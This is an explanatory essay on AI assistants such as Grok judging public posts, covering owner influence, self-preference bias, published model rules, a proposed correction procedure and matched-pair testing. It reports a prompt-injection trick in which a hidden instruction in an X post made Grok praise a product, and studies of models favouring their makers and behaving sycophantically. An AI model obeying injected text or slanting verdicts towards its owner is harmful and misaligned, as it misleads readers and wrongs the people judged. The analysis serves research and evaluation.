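The test provides only limited evidence about corrections. It used the API, so it reproduced the public assistant's prompts but not its searches or the threads it reads. Most of the questions also seem to have been about political opinions, where an answer can move right or left without becoming more or less accurate. Whether the library is reopening is a factual question, and even with a prompt to distrust the media, Grok would probably still rely on a council's notice about its own building. The owner's influence probably matters most when the evidence is thin, or when the choice is between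 "false" and "mixed".

### When Grok contradicts its owner

Musk has never had full control of what Grok says about him. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) asked Grok whether he spread misinformation, and it answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." He had promoted the new Grok 3 as "based", slang for saying what you think whatever others think. But Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) found that it answered controversial questions much like its rivals.

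Grok has also criticised X. In a conversation collected by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asked why X had restricted the accounts of two people in Turkey who supported an opposition boycott. Grok replied that X complied with Turkish law to avoid a ban, and that this served President Erdoğan's censorship goals despite Musk's stance on free speech. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok rates Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats', even though Musk funds Republican campaigns.

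*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes the most recent case, from November 8, 2026. Musk tagged Grok under a meme about slavery and asked whether the meme's claims were true. Grok called the meme "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted the account's praise of Nazism, and added that Musk had replied to it and reposted it several times before.

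The headline is about the second answer, but the first matters at least as much. Landymore describes the meme as playing down the Atlantic slave trade and spreading racist myths about slavery in Africa. If that is right, Grok gave its owner a favourable verdict on a misleading post and embarrassed him in the same thread. Reporters are also more likely to cover the embarrassing cases, because a chatbot that agrees with its owner is less of a story. Their reports show that Musk doesn't control every reply, but not how often Grok sides with him.

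#### Does Grokipedia favour Musk's candidates?

Koch and Posztos looked for a bias of that kind in Grokipedia. In November 2026, they compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 of the politicians, they also had an ideology score *x* based on votes in Congress, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. On average, Grokipedia's text leaned further right than Wikipedia's by

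0.067 + 0.227*x*.

The formula gives no shift when *x* is about −0.3. Grokipedia therefore tended to move strongly liberal politicians to the left and everyone else to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, although the formula also moves a politician at the exact centre 0.067 to the right.

The study found no special treatment for Musk's candidates. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference was 0.016 (interval −0.039 to 0.072). All these figures come from a classifier that can't reliably tell a text that supports a politician's views from one that only describes them. The study examined an encyclopedia, so Grok's verdicts in threads could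 follow a different pattern.

#### Instructions from strangers

Other people can steer Grok too. In February 2025, Willison described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who posted an invented word on X next to a hidden instruction. Grok searched X while answering, so anyone who used the word in a question got a haiku praising the AI product Glif. This is a prompt injection, in which an assistant treats text it reads for information as a command. Someone who disliked Nadia could in principle try it in a reply under her post.

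In August 2026, Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch" after it falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. But an assistant that reads public posts before replying will always be exposed to this kind of interference, so its owner can blame interference for the assistant's mistakes, and outsiders will have trouble checking that claim.

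### Can a model favour its owner without instructions?

Information about which company made it seems to be enough to bias a model towards that company. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of competing models. On its public website, GPT-4o's pairings favoured GPT over Gemini 98.4 percent of the time. Through the API, where it apparently had no information about which model it was, the figure was 52.7 percent, close to chance. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94.3 percent. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

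The preference extended to the models' companies and chief executives, and telling Gemini to be neutral did not reduce it. Almost every assistant's system prompt, including the published Grok 4 prompt, begins by identifying the assistant and who built it. That line could therefore bias answers about the owner, even though it looks like a harmless label.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a similar bias in discussions of real news, which are closer to judging a post than sorting words is. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative stories about those companies and asked for responses in 25 different ways. They measured whether each company's models were more favourable in responding to stories about their own maker than to stories about the other companies. The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is always favourable to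 its own company and always unfavourable to the rest.

xAI's models scored 0.15. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also favoured their makers, but the test found no such evidence for Meta, Google or Alibaba. In one example, Grok 4.3 read about Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views and called it "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. Willison had written about the searches five days before xAI's statement. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't a typical answer.

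The bias can be small or reversed. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post that tagged an AI company, then asked them to estimate the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 percent lower when it tagged Google.

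Nobody could spot differences of this size in a single reply. Finke and Casper needed thousands of responses to find them, and could not tell whether the companies had intended them. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal such a bias either, because the prompt doesn't have to mention the owner's interests.

### When the government sets the limits

The owners of Weibo and WeChat answer to the Chinese government for what their assistants say. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a user asks Weibo's CommentRobot or WeChat's Yuanbao to judge a post that criticises the Communist Party, the law prohibits some replies regardless of the evidence.

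Anyone can read this law, unlike Grok's current prompt. But the companies decide which topics are too risky, and a user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether the law required it or the company was being cautious. X's owner has more freedom in the United States, although X also restricts accounts elsewhere to comply with local law, as Grok told the user asking about Turkey.

Finke and Casper's results suggest that obeying a government and protecting a company are separate problems. Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same Chinese rules, but only DeepSeek's models detectably favoured their maker. Meta's models showed no such bias, which shows that a company can own both a social platform and an AI model without the model playing down its scandals. Meta may train its models differently, and the test did not include the Meta AI account on Threads.

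### Would competition keep the owner honest?

Commercial pressure could plausibly discourage xAI from biasing Grok's verdicts. Grok makes its mistakes in public, where rivals, journalists and users can collect them. xAI promises a "maximally truth-seeking" assistant, so bias would damage its product. Users who stop trusting Grok can switch to Perplexity or ChatGPT, so xAI has a reason to keep their trust by not interfering with the verdicts.

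The events of 2025 partly support this. xAI removed the February instruction, switched off the reply account in July and deleted the flattery in November, each time after public ridicule or outrage. But competition can penalize a company much more easily for a scandal than for a slight slant. The *Times* found a slant that had built up over two months of small changes, and it needed old copies of the prompts to measure it.

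Customers want more than accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reports that Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, in contrast to its rivals' more cautious answers. That pitch is aimed at people who want a certain outlook. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that traced the slant of American newspapers to what their readers demanded. If AI companies compete in the same way, each could end up with a loyal audience and a bias that matches it. Grok's users already lean Republican.

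Competition also gives Nadia little protection. Colin can switch to Perplexity if he dislikes Grok's answers, but Nadia can't choose which assistant a stranger asks about her post. xAI also loses little if she stops trusting Grok, unless she also leaves X.

### Profiting from the argument and judging it

Someone has to be able to change an assistant quickly. If xAI had been unable to edit or disable Grok in July 2025, the antisemitic replies would have continued longer. The Hamburg court's order against xAI also assumes that the company can stop Grok from repeating a false claim. Owner control is therefore objectionable mostly when it is secret or serves the owner's interests in the dispute.

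X profits from lively arguments whether or not anyone in them is right. xAI's explanation of Grok's July posts is the clearest evidence that this interest can affect what an assistant writes. xAI said an instruction to "keep it engaging" helped push Grok into unethical replies. It also said the instruction was an old one added by mistake, but someone had once thought it suitable for an account that people use to check facts.

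Musk also takes part in the disputes that Grok judges. He posts constantly, tags Grok himself and spends heavily on elections. America PAC reported spending more than $270 million across the 2024 and 2026 campaigns, according to Koch and Posztos, and voters were asking Grok about political posts throughout the 2026 campaign. An owner in this position can benefit from a false verdict without ordering it. If he complains about an answer in public, as Musk did in June 2025, employees who want to please him may change the prompt on their own. If Babuschkin's account of the February instruction is true, an employee protected Musk without being asked.

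## What rules should govern a public correction?

A company writing rules for correcting people like Nadia could start from two long documents published by AI developers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives OpenAI's models more specific instructions, often with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since that version, dated October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of August 18, 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one in "@grok explain why she's lying".

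Neither document governs Grok, which follows xAI's instructions. Both mostly concern an assistant that is helping a user, and Nadia isn't the user.

### What the published rules require

Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than most people. Askell and colleagues rule out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a disappointing gift. They call a deliberately vague answer "epistemic cowardice" if it is meant to placate people or avoid controversy. They also count misleading emphasis as deception, even when every statement is true.

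The rules on honesty allow compassion in choosing what to emphasise. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight. Similarly, an assistant could mention that Nadia was right about Friday, but it couldn't call a false post "mixed" to spare her feelings. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, lists balancing honesty with compassion among the tradeoffs the constitution covers.

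Under OpenAI's rule on sycophancy, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Colin should therefore get the same account of the roof repairs whether he writes "is this true?" or "explain why she's lying". Another OpenAI rule, which users and developers can't override, requires the same standards in similar cases. In its example, Mike and Maria submit identical proofs and should get identical scores. Similarly, the same claim in a thread should get the same verdict whoever posted it.

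On contested politics, both companies want balanced information and neutral wording, but neither wants false balance about facts. Whether the library will reopen is a factual question, but the assistant could set out the arguments without picking a side on the political question of whether the council should have spent the money on a new roof.

OpenAI also warns that models might make errors such as sharing false and damaging information about a person, which social media could then amplify. Its remedies include avoiding the error, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves.

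A rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sycophancy.

### What they leave open

Askell and colleagues distinguish between Claude's "principals", on whose behalf it acts, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operator who builds a product with Claude, and the user. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards other people in a conversation. Askell and colleagues give the examples of someone on the other side of a translation or a negotiation, who would normally have agreed to take part, whereas Nadia agreed only to post in public.

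Some of the firmest protections apply only to users. For example, an operator can't make Claude demean users in ways they wouldn't want. In a thread, that rule would protect Colin, but Nadia would have to rely on the more general duty to consider other people's wellbeing and on limits on defamation and harm to third parties. If she tagged the assistant herself, she would become a user and gain the stronger protection. It would be odd if she had to join an argument that a stranger started to get it.

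The rules on abuse raise a similar problem. OpenAI tells its models not to be gratuitously abusive towards individuals unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. In its example, the model should roast a balding computer science professor who asks to be roasted, so the target has consented. If Colin asked for a roast of Nadia, his request might satisfy the wording of the rule even though she hadn't consented. Anthropic's closest example, a user who wants brutal honesty about their own work, also doesn't settle whether one person can consent for another.

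OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty also focuses on the user. OpenAI asks the model to consider how much a wrong answer could harm the user who relies on it, but in the thread a wrong answer would mostly harm Nadia. OpenAI also advises asking the user for clarification, but Colin can't clarify what Nadia meant.

### Whose interests should come first?

Someone who cares most about the bystanders might want the assistant to be blunt. Nadia's neighbours outnumber her, and some of them may be about to write angry letters to the council. If the assistant softens its answer, people who only read the first few words may miss the correction. On this view, it is fair for someone who spreads a false claim to be a little embarrassed.

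This is a good argument for clarity, but it gives little reason to be blunt. In the milk experiment, insults did not detectably increase persuasion. The argument is also weaker for a typical reply, because too few people read it to justify humiliating someone for their benefit.

Nadia's post accuses the council of closing a library without warning, so the reputations of the council's staff are at stake as well as her own. Some would still have the assistant protect her from embarrassment, because she never asked for a verdict and may find it easier to post a follow-up if nobody has made her look foolish. But if the assistant protects her by obscuring the facts, it leaves a false accusation standing against the staff.

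A more modest approach is to give evidence without a verdict. The assistant would post the council's notice and let readers draw their own conclusions. This responds to Askell and colleagues' worry that an AI talking to huge numbers of people could make their views more alike. It would also help readers notice when the assistant had misread a source.

The assistant still has to choose the evidence, and that choice can be as biased as a verdict. Readers may also not open the link. When the evidence is as clear as the council's notice, readers can tell from an accurate summary whether the claim is true, so leaving out the verdict changes little. Giving evidence instead of a verdict makes more difference when good sources conflict, because a one-word verdict would hide the disagreement.

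Finally, an assistant could refuse to publicly judge posts by private individuals. A senator has staff, an audience and easy access to reporters, while Nadia may have a few dozen followers. The assistant could answer Colin privately, which would satisfy his curiosity without starting a public argument.

The drawback of this rule is that it would also stop the assistant from defending private people. About half of Grok's plain verdicts support the author, and the assistant would have to withhold those too. It couldn't solve this by answering only when a post was true, because readers would soon learn that silence meant "false". OpenAI deals with the same problem in its rules on confidential instructions, since a refusal reveals nothing only if the model would have refused whatever the answer was.

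A better version of the rule would let the assistant judge a private person's claim but not the person. It could tell readers that the library will reopen, but it couldn't call Nadia careless or dishonest.

### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal. No company has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The order of the steps matters because the assistant settles the facts in the first two, before it considers who wrote the post or how to word the reply.

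| Step | Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the claim | Identify a claim that someone could check. If the post contains only an opinion, a joke or a prediction, explain that and give no verdict. | Values: an assistant shouldn't rule on matters of opinion |
| 2. Weigh the evidence | Give a verdict only if a reliable source addresses this claim, and not just the wider story. Otherwise, state what is known and what is missing. | Evidence that wrong verdicts mislead readers; how sure to be is a value judgement |
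| 3. Consider who the author is | If the author is a private person, leave out their character, motives and earlier posts. If the author is a public figure, include their public record only where it bears on the claim. | Values |
| 4. Address everyone | Write about the claim, in words that would be fair to the author as well as the requester. | Mostly values |
| 5. Begin with the facts | Write a first sentence that would leave someone who read nothing else with an accurate belief. | Some evidence that readers misjudge or are misled by unclear answers |
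| 6. Show sources and doubts | Name and link the source. Attach any doubt to the part that is uncertain. | Evidence on the effects of doubt; values on letting readers check |
| 7. Decline mockery | Answer the factual question and leave out the insult. Mention the refusal in a few words at most. | Values; the evidence shows only that insults don't detectably help |
| 8. Know when to stop | Give one verdict per claim in each thread. Send later requesters to it unless there is new evidence. Always consider the author's first objection. | Values; untested |
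| 9. Correct mistakes visibly | Post the correction where people saw the mistake, and state plainly who was right. | Values; untested |

#### Finding the claim

Nadia's post says that the library closes on Friday, that it is closing for good, and that there was no vote and no warning. The council's notice confirms the Friday closure but contradicts the claims that it is permanent and came without warning. The notice doesn't show whether the council voted, so the assistant shouldn't say that it did. The correction should start with the claim that the library is closing for good, because that matters most to her neighbours.

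#### How sure should the assistant be?

OpenAI ranks a model's possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how confident a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse one response is than another.

Suppose these outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1.5 and −4 points, and that the assistant has a probability *p* of being right. A hedged verdict is then better than none when

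0.7*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above about 68 percent. A plain verdict is better than a hedged one when

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0.7*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 89 percent. If these points count only the harm to Colin, they leave out most of the harm in a thread. Suppose that counting Nadia's as well doubles the cost of both kinds of wrong answer.

| | Counting only the requester | Doubling the cost of a mistake to include the author |
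|---|---|---|
| A hedged verdict is better than none | Above 68% | Above 81% |
| A plain verdict is better than a hedged one | Above 89% | Above 94% |

The points are invented, but any values in the same order would require more certainty when a mistake does more harm. Suppose Grok's "false" verdicts were right 80 percent of the time, which is about how often Perplexity agreed with them. In an average case, that accuracy would justify a hedged answer if only Colin's interests counted, but no verdict if Nadia's counted too. A council's notice about its own building could still justify a plain verdict, but a video from a war zone usually couldn't.

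An assistant may not accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Its developer could estimate this by checking its past verdicts separately for each kind of claim, and make it more cautious about the kinds it often gets wrong.

#### Private people and public figures

Here, a public figure is someone who holds or seeks public office, speaks for an organisation or has a large audience on the subject of the post. When in doubt, the assistant should treat the person as private. One viral post doesn't make a private person a public figure, although the assistant can still correct the post.

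Whether a post's author is a private person or a public figure affects only what the assistant may add about them, not the verdict or the evidence needed for it. A mistake might hurt a private person more, but one about a senator might mislead more voters, so there is no simple reason to be less careful with either.

#### Requests that are mocking, or might be

For ambiguous requests like Colin's, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who sent Colin's question would deserve an answer, but some would want material to use in an attack. A short, factual reply answers the first group and gives the second very little to use.

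If Colin openly asks for a joke that mocks Nadia, the assistant should tell him it is leaving the joke out. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about any part of a task it declines, instead of quietly doing a worse job. But a lecture on kindness would embarrass Colin in front of the same neighbours, so the assistant can just say "I'll skip the roast" and then give the facts.

#### One verdict for each claim

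Under the proposal, the assistant would give Nadia one verdict on her post, however many people asked about it, and would send later requesters a link to that verdict. The platform could also show the existing reply to anyone about to ask the same question.

Repeating one verdict produces the same average number of errors as answering each person separately. If 100 people ask about a video and each answer has a 31 percent chance of being wrong, separate answers would contain 31 errors on average. A single repeated answer would have a 31 percent chance of being wrong all 100 times, which also averages 31 errors. But with a repeated answer, readers wouldn't see contradictory verdicts, and one correction could fix every copy. The assistant would have to check its answer again when new evidence appeared, or it could repeat the same mistake all day.

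If Nadia objects and offers new evidence, such as something the librarian told her, the assistant should reconsider. If she offers none, it should explain once what would change the verdict, then let her have the last word.

#### Correcting the assistant's own mistake

If the assistant wrongly told Colin that the library would reopen, it could post this correction: "I was wrong to say that the library will reopen. The council has confirmed that it closes for good on Friday, so the original post was right about that." Nadia, who wrote the original post, needs the last part because her neighbours may have stopped believing her.

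The correction should appear with the original reply and, if the platform allows it, under Nadia's post, because a correction attached only to the reply could vanish if Colin deleted his request. The wrong reply should stay visible with a clear label, so that people who saw it know which claim to discard. But if the reply falsely accused a person, the company should remove the accusation and leave a notice explaining that it was false.

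Some of this requires more than an instruction to the model. The platform would have to let the assistant find its earlier replies, link to them and attach corrections.

### Four replies to Colin

These replies all answer Colin's original question, "@grok is this true?"

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "False. The library is not closing for good." |
| Mocking | "Put the candles away, Nadia. It's a new roof, not a funeral. Back in six weeks." |
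| Evasive | "There are different views about the library's future. Readers may want to contact the council for more information." |
| Recommended | "Not for good. The library closes on Friday for six weeks of roof repairs and then reopens, according to a notice the council posted last month." The reply also links to the notice. |

The blunt reply is accurate and civil enough, but it leaves out the Friday closure. A neighbour who trusts it might turn up that afternoon and find the doors locked. It also gives no source, so Nadia can't see where she went wrong.

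The mocking reply is more informative than the blunt one, since it mentions the repairs and when the library will reopen. But it names Nadia and makes fun of her. The neighbours learn nothing from the mention of candles, and someone could share a screenshot of the line long after the roof is repaired.

The evasive reply is polite but unhelpful, because it treats a settled fact as a matter of opinion and sends readers to look for a notice the assistant has already found. Nadia might prefer it for an hour or two, but her neighbours would stay angry with the council.

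The recommended reply begins with "Not for good", which corrects the false part of the post without denying that the library will close. It doesn't mention Nadia. It gives the date of the notice to correct her claim that there was no warning, but presents the date as a fact about the council, not as proof that she should have known. The reply leaves out the vote because the assistant has no evidence about it.

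If Colin had asked why Nadia was lying, the assistant could have given the same reply and added, "Nothing here shows that the post was a deliberate lie." Without that sentence, readers might have taken the factual correction as support for his accusation.

### Harder cases

#### The author is a senator

Suppose a senator posts Nadia's claim word for word and blames the closure on the other party. The verdict on the library stays the same, but the assistant can now name the senator and mention her public record if it bears on the claim. If she had voted to fund the repairs, readers would have good reason to want to know.

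The assistant shouldn't call a senator a liar without evidence that she knew her claim was false. It can say "The senator voted for the repair budget in March" and let voters judge for themselves. It should also use the same words it would use for a senator from the other party. Whether the repairs were a good use of money is a separate question, and the assistant shouldn't take sides on it.

#### The claim is half true

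Suppose a post says the library is closing for good on Friday, but only the upstairs reading room is, and the rest will reopen after six weeks. A verdict of "mixed" would be correct, but it wouldn't tell readers which part to believe. The assistant could write: "This is partly true. The upstairs reading room closes for good on Friday, but the rest of the library reopens after six weeks."

This reply begins with the permanent closure because Nadia was right about it and her neighbours may still want to fight it. A different order could be just as accurate. If she had posted about the children's section, which will reopen, the assistant should have begun with that. The aim is to address what people are worried about, not to compliment the author before giving bad news.

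#### The evidence is an hour old

Suppose part of the library's roof fell in an hour ago. The council has closed the building for the day, and a local reporter has posted that the damage may be too expensive to repair. Nadia writes that the library is closing for good.

When a claim is unconfirmed, the assistant should say so rather than call it true or false. It could write: "This isn't confirmed. As of 3 p.m., the council has closed the library for today and hasn't announced whether it will reopen." The reply includes a time because it may soon be out of date. It also includes what is known, which helps readers more than "I'm not sure".

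The assistant should check again when the council makes an announcement and update the same reply. Many people who saw the first version will have left the thread by then, which is another reason not to guess.

#### The author owns the platform

If the platform's owner posts a false claim, the assistant should follow the same procedure and disclose the connection: "This account belongs to the owner of X, whose company runs this assistant." It shouldn't use the owner's other posts as evidence that the claim is true. It also shouldn't be harsher than usual to prove its independence.

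Refusing to judge the owner's posts would exempt the platform's most powerful person from a check that applies to everyone else, even though it may seem more neutral. OpenAI takes a similar view of requests about itself. In one of its examples, the model should write a critique of the company's decision to keep its models closed when a user asks for one.

The published rules only partly protect against a platform owner who wants a favourable verdict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. But OpenAI gives other companies that build on its models much more freedom. They can tell the model to argue for one side of a political issue, or to deflect when a user asks which model it runs on. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception, but a platform owner could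 still influence verdicts a good deal without breaking them.

Askell and colleagues are stricter about false statements. An operator can't instruct Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, but it can tell Claude not to discuss certain subjects, and a platform could make its owner one of them. Claude would then tell Colin that it couldn't help with his question, and the owner's false post would go uncorrected. Rewording the model's rules can't fully solve this, because the owner can change them. The owner would have to publish the current instructions and let outsiders compare the model's verdicts on the owner's posts with those on other people's.

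### Does courtesy turn into evasion?

One could object that a model told to be considerate will gradually stop telling people they are wrong. It might replace "false" with "not quite accurate", and then with "a matter of perspective". Each change would seem kind, but bystanders would end up with no useful answer.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic report that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. They worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Similarly, a model trained to protect a post's author from embarrassment might learn that it should avoid disagreement.

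The proposal tries to prevent this by limiting what courtesy can change. The assistant can leave out an insult, a name or a guess about someone's motives, but not the fact that answers the question. It also reaches its verdict before it considers the author. One check is to show the reply's first sentence to someone who hasn't seen the thread and ask whether the library is closing for good. If they can't tell, the reply is evasive.

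The objection is harder to answer when the evidence is uncertain. If the assistant counts the harm to Nadia, it must be more certain before it corrects her, so it will sometimes give no verdict on a post that later proves false. Some readers will believe the post in the meantime. Someone who puts bystanders first could reasonably choose a lower threshold and accept that the assistant will wrongly correct more authors. Research can measure how often each choice leads to an error, but it can't settle how many neighbours would have to be misled for that to be as bad as wrongly correcting one person in public.

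## How can a correction style be tested?

A developer could check whether an assistant follows the proposed procedure by giving it hundreds of threads like Nadia's and scoring the replies. Researchers already have sycophancy benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method). Most imitate a private chat with one user, so an assistant that wrongly sides with the user harms nobody else in the conversation.

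Models are also designed around one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software normally has a single "user" role for human messages. If several people write, the software puts their names in front of their messages and joins everything under that role. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. It uses "non-user" for someone who is affected by an assistant but doesn't operate it, which describes Nadia until she tags Grok herself.

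### What sycophancy benchmarks measure

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known benchmark of social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when they need criticism or correction. It draws partly on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model's score is the share of its replies that protect the user's self-image minus the share of human replies that do. Across 11 models, the average score was 45 percentage points.

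One test in ELEPHANT comes close to what a thread requires. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged blameless and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking. The tested models did this in 48 percent of pairs on average, from 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for Llama-3-8B. But neither person reads what the model told the other, as they could in a public thread. The two versions also differ in more than point of view, because a person wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other.

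The newest ELEPHANT results, from November 2026, show that the same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to four models through their APIs and public chat websites. The table shows the share of results that were socially sycophantic, combining the four kinds they measured.

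| Model | Public website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The study doesn't show what caused the differences, though the websites' system prompts are an obvious candidate. Since neither the API nor the websites are reliably more sycophantic, a tester can't predict how a public account will behave by adjusting API results upwards.

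*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that ELEPHANT can count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. Its own benchmark scores sycophancy and coldness separately, over conversations in which a simulated user pushes back for several rounds. Of the eight models tested, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, failing 26.2 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. It was also the coldest, failing 26.4 percent of the scenarios about acknowledging what the user had shared, while no other model failed more than 5.5 percent.

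Telling the eight models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic but also colder, and Grok's coldness rate rose to 40.0 percent. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of the added coldness in the four models that received it. The team had tuned that prompt to its own scoring rules, so the prompt might work less well elsewhere. The results still support scoring accuracy and respect separately when testing corrections.

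But FIGS measures warmth towards the user, so an assistant could pass by comforting Colin while belittling Nadia. About 94 percent of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply. A feed assistant usually replies once, so these rates are more relevant to cases where Colin or Nadia argues with it.

Models may judge Nadia more harshly than they would if she were the user. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the same posts as a stranger's account and as the user's own. When a model had criticised the stranger's behaviour, it left that criticism out of its reply to the user in 27.7 to 46.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models were told to evaluate the stranger but were given no instructions with the user's post, which may explain part of the gap. The posts were also about conduct, so we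 would need a similar test with factual claims to learn whether a model is more lenient with an author who asks for the check herself.

### What multi-party benchmarks measure

Benchmarks built on group conversations mostly test whether an assistant can follow them. The most realistic is PITCH, from *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). For this benchmark, 89 people chatted in small groups, wrote messages that an AI could usefully have added, and marked when they would have wanted each one. Fifteen models then read the chats turn by turn and decided when to post the messages. The models chose a moment that some participant considered ideal 19.0 percent of the time, compared with 23.7 percent for people who hadn't been in the chat. Nearly half of the models' choices were too early for every participant.

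Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on how well they serve several users with conflicting aims. The benchmarks *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), *MultiTalk* (2026) and *GroupMemBench* (2026) cover other skills.

| Source | What it tests | What it misses for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | When to add a useful message to a group chat | The messages are fixed, so accuracy and tone don't vary |
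| Yang and colleagues | Whose instructions to follow, what to keep private and how to schedule a meeting | Everyone is a user, and rank settles conflicting instructions |
| *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* | Whom a speaker is addressing and who could plausibly speak next | Whether the reply is fair to the people it discusses |
| *MultiTalk* | Taking part in a spoken meeting, including handling disagreement | Participants are in a meeting together, not strangers in a public thread |
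| *GroupMemBench* | Remembering threaded conversations in which the right answer can depend on who asks | The verdict on a public claim should be the same whoever asks |

A correction test could borrow the threads and the multiple speakers from these benchmarks, and the opposing points of view from ELEPHANT.

### Building matched pairs

The offline test proposed here uses pairs of threads that are identical except for one feature. Any difference in the assistant's replies that the feature doesn't justify is a fault. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a useful template. Its 60 disputes each appear in four versions, which vary which person is "me" and whose story comes first. Varying the order prevents a preference for the first story from being mistaken for a preference for the user.

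The first step is to collect real threads, which can come from the @GrokSet collection. It provides post IDs instead of text, so a tester has to retrieve the posts from X and will miss any that are no longer available. The most common thread length is three posts, so most test threads should be short. The tester should rewrite the threads with invented people and places, both to protect privacy and because a famous dispute may be in a model's training data.

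**The second step is to hold the evidence constant.** Each thread needs a claim that a document, such as the council's notice, can prove or disprove. In the main version of the test, the assistant receives the same saved search results every time, because a new web page could change its answer between the two halves of a pair. A separate version with live search can show whether the assistant finds the evidence by itself.

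**Step 3: change one feature.** The last column below shows which differences in the reply the proposed procedure would allow.

| Feature | First version | Second version | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's party | Her profile names one party | Her profile names the other | Nothing |
| Author's fame | A private person | A senator | Mention of a relevant public record |
| Closeness to the owner | The platform's owner | An equally famous person with no connection to the company | A sentence disclosing the connection |
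| Requester's tone | "Is this true?" | "Explain why she's lying" | A sentence about the lack of evidence for a lie |
| Truth of the claim | The notice announces six weeks of repairs | The notice announces a permanent closure | The verdict and the facts supporting it |

The last row catches an assistant that passes the other rows by calling everything "mixed". The owner should be compared with someone equally famous, because a comparison with Nadia would change both fame and ownership. The effect of party is harder to isolate because some claims are more plausible from one side, so a post about a library roof is a better choice than one about a party's own tax plan.

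**The fourth step is to repeat each thread**, because models can answer the same question differently each time. In Klem and Peters' study, three runs of the same prompt got the same score on validation, indirectness and framing in only 75.8 percent of cases. Suppose an assistant calls Nadia's post "false" 80 percent of the time and "mixed" the other 20 percent. Two runs of the same thread would then disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a 32 percent disagreement between matched threads would not be a sign of bias.

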